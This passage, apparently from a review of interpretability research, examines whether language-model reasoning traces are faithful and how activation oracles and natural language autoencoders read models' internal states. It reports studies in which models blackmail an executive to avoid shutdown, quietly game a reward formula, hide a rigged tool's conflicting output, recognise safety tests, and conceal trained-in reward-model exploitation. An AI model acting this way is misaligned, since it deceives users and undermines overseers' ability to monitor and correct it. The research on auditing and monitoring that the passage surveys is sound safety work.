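One question stated that 30% of an invented people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper presents this as choosing the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The wrong answer is good evidence that the model used the altered reasoning, because the question still contained the correct 24%.

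The results for five of the datasets show how much this varied. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Dataset | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
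| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the easy science questions, the model mostly gave the same answer regardless of changes to its reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than in any other dataset except AQuA.

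Replacing the written reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. So the gains from written reasoning didn't seem to come from extra computation alone or from a code hidden in the phrasing. On most tasks, larger models relied less on the written reasoning than smaller ones did.

Zaman and Srivastava applied a version of the filler test to reasoning that omitted a hint. They replaced the whole text with three dots, which changed the answer in up to 60% of cases for their small models and up to 72% for two larger ones, though the share was far lower in many settings.

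If changing a step changes the answer, that is fairly clear evidence that the model relies on the step, but an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from altering or deleting single steps, which it attributes to redundancy because a model can recover the right answer from the other steps. If the loan trace gives the repayments as 950 a month in one line and as 38% of income in another, corrupting either line might not change the answer, even though the model relies on the information.

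### Measuring one sentence at a time

Truncation can also miss the importance of a sentence whose effect comes later in the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially headed towards 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to 19. Forcing an answer right after that sentence would have missed its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

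They therefore let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else there. They set aside replacements that meant much the same as the original and compared the final answers. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is an answer's probability without the sentence and q its probability with it:

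effect = the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the answers

If the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the effect is zero. If a sentence raises the chance of the right answer from 30% to 80%, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the effect is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 solutions of hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects than those that did calculations. Forcing answers had suggested the opposite. Both findings can be true, because a calculation may be necessary for the answer and still be almost inevitable once the model has chosen a plan. The thirteenth sentence is therefore the place to look for why the model reached 19, even though it contains no result.

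As a check, they also blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time and measured the change in later sentences. The two methods' results correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average, so either method's ranking of sentences is approximate.

### Reasons that return and edits that don't fit

A model may also restate a deleted sentence in other words. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, accounted for this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. In their fictional scenario, an AI system learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning often includes sentences about their own survival.

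In four reasoning models, sentences about survival were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Their effect was between about 0.001 and 0.003 on the same measure, smaller than that of sentences that planned the threat. Macar and colleagues conclude that the remarks about survival work more like rationalizations than causes, although a reader would naturally take survival to be the motive. They accept that this motive could influence the model internally without depending on those sentences.

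The researchers also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or another run, barely changed the rate of blackmail. Many of these fitted badly with what came before, and the model ignored or soon contradicted them. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail.

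This suggests that earlier experiments underestimated how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. In the study by Lanham and colleagues, a version of the model without its later training wrote the added mistakes, so some of them may have fitted badly too. The study's figures are better read as lower limits on that dependence.

### Hidden influences that work through the text

Macar and colleagues then studied reasoning that omits an influence on the answer. They chose 40 questions on which a hint had made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two sentences, and so on. At each point, they had the model finish the response 100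 times.

The model chose the hinted answer more often as the researchers pasted in more sentences. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had apparently affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

Something similar may explain biased hiring decisions. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B applications for an IT job that were identical except for the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Race and gender almost never appear in models' written reasoning, but the rest of its content varies with them. For example, the text for one candidate might include a remark that a previous job was more senior, which made the model more likely to reject the applicant as overqualified. On average across eight résumés,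 differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. This figure comes from a regression, not from edits to the text, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the résumés, so it shows an association more than a measured cause.

If the bank's model works this way, the refusal does depend on the four steps about repayments. With a different postcode, the model might have written about the applicant's savings instead. The trace then passes the test of dependence but fails the test of completeness, even though every sentence in it may be true. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", which they think describes such texts better than "rationalization" because the model hasn't settled on its answer and then invented support for it.

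### Training on traces from the wrong problem

These experiments leave the question of meaning open. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Beyond Semantics* by training small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each model learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, and then the path.

A* gives every cell it considers a score, f = g + h. Here g is the number of steps taken from the start, and h estimates the distance still to go by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. It always continues from the cell with the lowest score. If a cell at position (5, 7) is 3 steps from the start, 4 columns from the goal and 2 rows from it, then g is 3, h is 6 and f is 9. The trace records the cell like this:

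`create 5 7 c3 c6`

Every symbol has a fixed meaning, so software can check each line against the maze, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

Models trained on correct traces found far more paths than models trained on paths alone, but they often gave a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers then swapped the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with another maze's trace. Models trained on this data did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the paths but did not consistently make the traces more valid. Trace length also had little to do with how much computation the maze required.

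For the models trained on swapped traces, the line `create 5 7 c3 c6` doesn't record that the model examined that cell. The result doesn't establish what the line does instead. The path might depend on the symbols through some meaning other than the written one, or the model might ignore their content and benefit from them in another way. Rows of dots gave Lanham and colleagues' model no such benefit, but nobody had trained that model to use them.

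*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found a similar gap in small models that had already learned ordinary language. After further training on correct traces and answers, Llama 3.2 1B still wrote correct traces before wrong answers in up to 51.8% of cases on one dataset, 94.8% on another and 5.5% on a third. Training on traces that software had verified generally gave the worst answers, while training on DeepSeek-R1's long, rambling reasoning mostly gave the best.

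*Position* (2025) urges researchers to stop describing such text as thinking and criticizes studies that treat its length as a measure of effort. The maze results support that criticism, but they are weaker evidence about a bank's chatbot because the maze models, unlike the chatbot, never saw ordinary language. Only the traces connected the models' symbols to a common meaning, and the researchers deliberately removed that connection. The experiments still show that a good answer is not enough to infer that the words before it mean what they appear to mean.

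### Does a chain of thought explain anything?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for distrusting chains of thought as explanations. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. In a sample of 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

Under one definition, a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and the text discloses all the relevant causes. The evidence that models fall short of this includes hints they use but don't mention and errors they silently correct. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16 cm instead of 13. It then adds 13 to the other sides, 5 and 12, and correctly gives the perimeter as 30 cm. Following the written steps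 would have given 33, so the answer didn't depend on the line with the mistake.

One reply is that some tasks are too hard to do without writing. The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones, so a calculation can pass through at most 48 layers in sequence in a single round, however long the input is. The next round can start from the token the model has just written, so n written tokens allow a sequence of up to 48 × n layers. A task that needs more than 48 layers in sequence has to pass intermediate results through the text. Macar and colleagues, citing Emmons and colleagues (2025), use this argument to explain why models often have to state goals and conclusions explicitly when they reason about complex situations.

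The argument is sound and fits the earlier results. The model's answers depended most on the text for algebra questions, on which it scored only 28% without reasoning. But the argument establishes only that the text carries information the model needs. That information could be in a private code, and the text could omit other influences, as it did with the hints. A model may also not need the text for any task it can complete within its layers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found that interventions on a set of internal features had similar effects with and without written reasoning, which suggests that the model could use the same information either way.

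Comparing 38% with 35% takes very little computation, so the bank's model almost certainly doesn't need to write the comparison down. The argument from difficulty is therefore most useful for long proofs and elaborate plans, and offers little assurance about the short, everyday judgements that people most often want explained.

The two sides disagree less about the experiments than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want researchers to keep using chains of thought for communication but not to rely on them without further checks. They also accept that a chain of thought can omit parts of the computation and still give enough insight for a particular task. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they recommend much the same checks. Even Levy and colleagues, who deny that reasoning text is a faithful explanation, call it an important part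 of the process that leads to the answer.

They disagree about which omissions matter, and that depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone watching for a model that plans blackmail needs the plan to appear in the text, but can tolerate many other omissions. This reader may be able to rely on the model's dependence on its written reasoning, at least when the task is hard enough. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know the one factor the model left out, so the text has to be complete. Experiments that edit only the text can't establish completeness, because they can't edit a factor that isn't there.

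The sides also define "faithful" differently. Barez and colleagues require the reasoning steps to be sound, so an accurate account of a badly reasoned refusal would count as unfaithful. The same account would be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because the flaw would be in the decision rather than in the account of it.

### Training the answer to depend on the text

Some researchers try to train models so that the answer has to follow from the reasoning. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, had models write a short reasoning sequence and then produce the answer and the explanation from it separately. Neither text could influence the other. In their test on mortgage applications, with invented lending rules, one sequence was:

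`1,0,0,0,1`

The first four digits record decisions on the size of the loan relative to the property and on the applicant's income, age and debts. The last digit means the lender issues the mortgage. The explanation turns the digits into sentences.

The answers and explanations of five jointly trained models agreed in 82% to 87.5% of cases without the sequence and in every case with it. On a harder task with an abstract decision tree, Llama 3 8B without the sequence reached the right result in 98.5% of its explanations but only 47.5% of its answers, so it often gave a correct explanation for a decision it hadn't made. With the sequence, its explanations were less accurate but always agreed with its answers, and both were right 74.5% of the time.

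The answers and explanations could agree because both follow the application rather than the digits, so the researchers flipped digits at random in the decision-tree task. Almost all the changes carried over into both texts, which is direct evidence that they depend on the digits. However, this evidence comes from narrow tasks where the training data specified exactly which decisions the sequence should contain. The postcode could also still influence the digits themselves, as in Ambsdorf's two-model design.

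Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied self-driving models that look at the road, write a description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, and then produce a path for the car. Their strict definition of faithfulness requires the path to depend on the text, so if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's path must turn right. They consider this impractical to train for directly. Instead, they trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether each part is consistent with what came before, and rewarded the driving model for consistency as well as for accurate paths.

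On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded only path accuracy. The average path error rose by about 4%. Google's Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final results, so part of the gain could reflect Gemini's standards. Human annotators agreed with most of Gemini's labels in a sample of 100 traces.

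Consistency is also a weaker property than dependence. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model that is faithful in their strict sense is always consistent, but they point out that the reverse doesn't hold. A model can write a perfectly consistent account and still compute the path without using that account.

They also edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes and checked whether the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately. Both did in 7.6% of scenes with their model and in 4.6% with the best existing model they tested, a difference of about two scenes.

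## Translating a network's internal states into words

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can add 36 and 59 to get 95. If a user then asks how it did this, it describes the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the network's activity during the sum and found that it instead used two parallel routes, neither of which carried a one. One route estimated the total and the other worked out the last digit exactly, which together gave 95.

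The experiments in the last two sections would struggle to catch this. Both methods give the same totals, so changing the numbers doesn't tell them apart. The model writes its account after the answer, so editing the account can't affect the answer. The arithmetic in the account is also correct, so checking it turns up no errors. Someone has to look at the activations to discover that the model didn't run those steps.

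### Attribution graphs

Most of the numbers in an activation mean little on their own. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a replacement model, a second network that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. These parts, called features, each respond to something like a word, a place or a kind of number. An **attribution graph** shows which features contributed to which others in producing a particular output.

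Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". This is only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and substituting one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had stood for large southern cities, for example, there would be no reason to expect the capital of California.

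This intervention tests both whether the output depends on the feature and whether the feature has been interpreted correctly. However, two networks can produce the same outputs and still work differently, so a feature in the replacement network may not correspond to anything in the original. The answer "Sacramento" did come from the original model, though, and a misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that never appear. A bigger obstacle is that each graph covers only one prompt and takes a great deal of human effort.

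In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison between a model's account and its neural activity into a general framework. They interpret the model's internal states and score its self-explanation by how well it agrees with that interpretation. For the Dallas question, an explanation that includes Texas as a step should match a state that also represents Texas. The score can only be as good as the interpretation, and interpreting states by hand is slow. Other researchers have trained language models to interpret them.

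### Activation oracles

An **activation verbalizer** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples for which they already knew the right answers. The examples came from three tasks:

- answering questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, such as what tone they required
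- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting the words just before or just after the passage that the activations came from

The oracle never receives the text itself. Its prompt contains placeholders, and at an early layer the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions:

new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

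Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation under study, and the bars denote a vector's length. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing v's direction, so the oracle always receives inputs of a typical size.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets. Some of these models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but have been further trained never to write it. The oracle had to name the word using activations from a conversation in which the word didn't appear. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the network's internals. But on one of the study's three kinds of secret, a method that doesn't use activations did better than the oracle. That method starts a message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish the sentence.

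An oracle that is right a fifth of the time could still be useful if people could tell which answers were right. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess and don't express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and 20 secret words. When the hidden word was "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. Another wrote "100" almost every time.

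The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score would get 50%.

| Confidence score | Range over the four oracles |
|---|---|
| A number that the oracle writes | 40–53% |
| Share of 20 sampled answers that agree | 72–89% |
| The oracle's probability for each word on a list of 20 candidates | 92–96% |

The oracles were also more accurate when they chose from a list (53–65%) than when they answered in free text (22–43%). Many of the wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took up probability that could have gone to the hidden word. So the oracles had more information than their free-text answers showed, and their stated confidence was the least reliable indicator of it.

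The best method needs a list of possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't have such a list. The loan officer has the same problem if nobody has thought of the postcode as a possible answer.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. If someone asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, "yes" may sound plausible whatever the activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that needs neither questions nor known answers.

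An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a **natural language autoencoder**, or NLA, the code is English text. The system uses the model under study and two modified copies of it:

1. The original model processes some text, and the researchers save one activation, h, from one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a description, z, of four or five short passages.
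3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces a new activation, ĥ.

Training tries to make ĥ match h. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, is the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To judge whether that is good, the researchers compare it with the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation. This gives the **fraction of variance explained**:

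FVE = 1 − loss / loss from always guessing the average

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.4 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.08, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Training adjusts the weights of one copy, the reconstructor, to bring ĥ closer to h. The other copy, the verbalizer, writes descriptions and learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

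The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from its middle layers in place of a word. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers prevented this in two ways.

Training began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many short texts, prompted to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" where each text stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. This typically brought the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

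The other was a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues also applied to answers. The verbalizer can therefore improve its descriptions only while keeping roughly the style it started with.

The descriptions are in readable English, but their style and much of their vocabulary come from one language model's guesses about what another might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked whether the copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

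### Editing a description to change the behaviour

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses what the description mentions. To test whether it does, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

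The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

Then they added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's own activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". They reported that this worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

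Perhaps adding a vector made from the word "mouse" just makes a model more likely to write "mouse". Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it became much more likely to give an odd number, even though the edit didn't name odd or even numbers.

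However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice but question whether it was a belief about rewards. It could have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same intervention would have changed the answer either way.

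Methods other than the NLA also supported some of the findings. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so the user got the right number but a false impression of its source. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had calculated 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure.

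An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original question onwards, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model wrote its answer. The authors take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

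The NLA was also useful when nobody knew what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data.

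### Why themes are more reliable than details

NLA descriptions also contain **confabulations**, which are fluent, specific claims that are false. For example, the description of the carrot couplet quoted a sentence about a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such sentence. The rate of false claims about the input was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

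Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims from the descriptions and check them against the original texts. For a passage about Korean history, one description correctly gave the theme as records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Overall, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text.

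The training method probably explains this. A description that names the wrong Joseon king still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the mistake does little harm to the reconstruction, whereas a description of a cookery book would point it to an unrelated subject. Consistent with this, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the text, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be close.

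When the researchers compared descriptions of the last ten tokens in a passage, they also found that claims that recurred from token to token were more likely to be true. The verbalizer writes each description from a different activation, so an invented detail may well change while the theme persists. But a bias from the warm start could recur too, so repetition doesn't prove that a claim is true.

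These checks all test claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme or hiding a motive cannot be checked this way. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the error rate on checkable claims next to every uncheckable one, as the minimum error rate a reader should assume for it.

### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

Anthropic uses NLAs to find out whether its models recognise safety tests. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. In one run of a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, it did not do so and wrote nothing about being in a test. But the NLA's description of one activation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

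To measure this across many conversations, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each and had the NLA describe the activations at those tokens. A language model then graded each description, and the researchers counted a conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%.

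Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected anything, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share them for training.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect it:

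- **Tests compared with real use.** Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real coding sessions, the grader flagged 2 out of 50, both of them about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was under test and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness.
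- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like messages from ordinary users. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the range of chance.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this need not be a belief about being tested, since a state that represents artificial wording or exam-style formatting would show the same difference. For example, the researchers counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as showing awareness of being tested. But a model could recognise that format without concluding that anyone is testing it, as a student can recognise an exam question in a textbook.

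The percentages are also useful only for comparison. If the researchers had read 500 tokens in each conversation, they would probably have flagged more of them. They state that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is to the training goal itself. They imagine an NLA description with two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class affects the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction. The score can't show which account of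 the state's purpose is true, but intervening on the state could, because the accounts predict different effects.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested part of this argument on one publicly released NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. To compare candidate descriptions of an activation, it used the reconstructor to turn each description back into an activation, then chose the description whose activation was closer to the real one.

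The NLA's description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then made rival descriptions by changing a single claim in the original, such as changing the subject of one conversation from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval ran from about 47% to 73%.

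The angles between vectors show why the judge did so badly:

| Change to the original description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light rewording, every claim kept | 1.78 degrees |
| A description of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

A false description in the original words therefore tended to score better than a true one in new words. The light rewording had only a small effect compared with switching to another conversation, so a private code doesn't explain the result.

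The experiment gave the NLA some help, because the judge had trained alongside the verbalizer and could compare each candidate with the real activation, advantages that a person reading the description lacks. But Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and NLAs get many details wrong. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, the judge would have no reason to prefer one false word to the other. Some of the failure may therefore come from the verbalizer's errors. The work is a draft that covers one small NLA and few conversations, and the interval includes both guessing and a modest ability to detect falsehoods.

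An experiment by Zhang and Turner also indicates that an NLA can reach a high FVE without producing sensible descriptions. Denamganaï reports that they warm-started one NLA on implausible claims and another in the ordinary way. After full training, their FVEs were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. A language model judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6% of the second's. The second NLA's figure had been 21% after its warm start, before reinforcement learning lowered it. Nobody appears to have validated the language model's judgments, and a plausible claim can still be false.

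Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. They used steering for the rhyme, an attribution graph for the rigged tool and training data for the replies in Russian. In those cases the conclusion rests on the outside evidence, and the NLA helped them decide where to look. They never claimed that reconstruction certifies a description, so this partly answers the objection. But a few confirmed cases don't show how often such hypotheses are wrong, and the defence is weakest for hidden objectives and deliberate deception, where an ordinary model comes with no known answer to check against.

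Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to narrow the gap. A report would list claims that identify the state separately from claims about what the state does. To test one of the latter claims, someone would edit it and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the score gave the claim no support. If it does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two outputs and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

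Suppose the NLA's description of the loan model's activation just before "refuse" mentions a poor district. This might only reflect the postcode in the application. The bank could test whether the district matters by changing "poor" to "wealthy" in the description and steering the model with the difference. If this turned refusals into approvals, the bank would have evidence that the decision depended on the district.

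### Whether verbalizers add anything to the input

A verbalizer that merely summarised the conversation could still produce impressive descriptions. Denamganaï cites Anurin's finding that publicly released NLAs act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for a different model, with a loss equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Descriptions of something peculiar to one network would presumably transfer less well.

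Li and colleagues found that a reader could solve existing tests of verbalizers from the conversation alone, and that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. To rule out both, they designed a test around invented people. They train a model on facts about these people and then show it only a name, such as Maria Silva. If the verbalizer correctly names her favourite food, it must have got that fact from the model's internal states.

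The verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested did barely better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with 100 invented people and got better results. Their oracles for publicly available models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without the training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. The oracles had not been trained on these people, so they could have supplied the facts themselves only by guessing. The secret-word results also support the conclusion that oracles get information from the activations. Without activations, an oracle could be right at most once in 20 attempts on average, and all four of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles did better than that.

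So verbalizers can report things that aren't in the text, though not reliably. The largest test of this with an NLA used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive. Language models are often trained using a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers trained Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited such errors.

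Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the network. But when agents could search the original document collection, that search worked well by itself and the NLA gave no benefit.

The success is also harder to interpret than the results on invented people. The verbalizer in this audit began as a copy of the target model, so it had already learned the content of the documents. When it described an activation from a chocolate recipe as a case of reward-model bias, it could have drawn on the activation or on what it had already learned. An auditor may not mind, because the description reveals the motive either way. But the description shows that the motive was active while the model wrote the recipe only if it came from the activation.

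AuditBench is a larger set of tests, with 56 models that had planted behaviours. Tools that only converse with a model did better in these tests than tools that read its activations, including activation oracles. Denamganaï, who summarises these results, adds that some tools worked well alone but failed when an AI investigator used them.

### What verbalizers miss

An NLA reads one layer at one token, so it can miss information held elsewhere. In the audit, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the planted motive. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual habits such as the chocolate but not the reason for them. The best layer also varies between models. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles found the secret word in 6% of cases using activations from halfway through the network and in 41% using those from three-quarters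 of the way through.

Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and don't know whether an NLA would find such information.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token is impractical in conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Researchers have to choose which tokens to examine, and they can miss important ones.

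In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so the researchers knew what the NLA should find. The NLA flagged fewer conversations than simply reading the model's text did. This was partly because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand seldom included the relevant sentence, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence didn't mention a test. If a description of the loan model's activations left out the postcode, that would be similarly weak evidence that the postcode had played no part.

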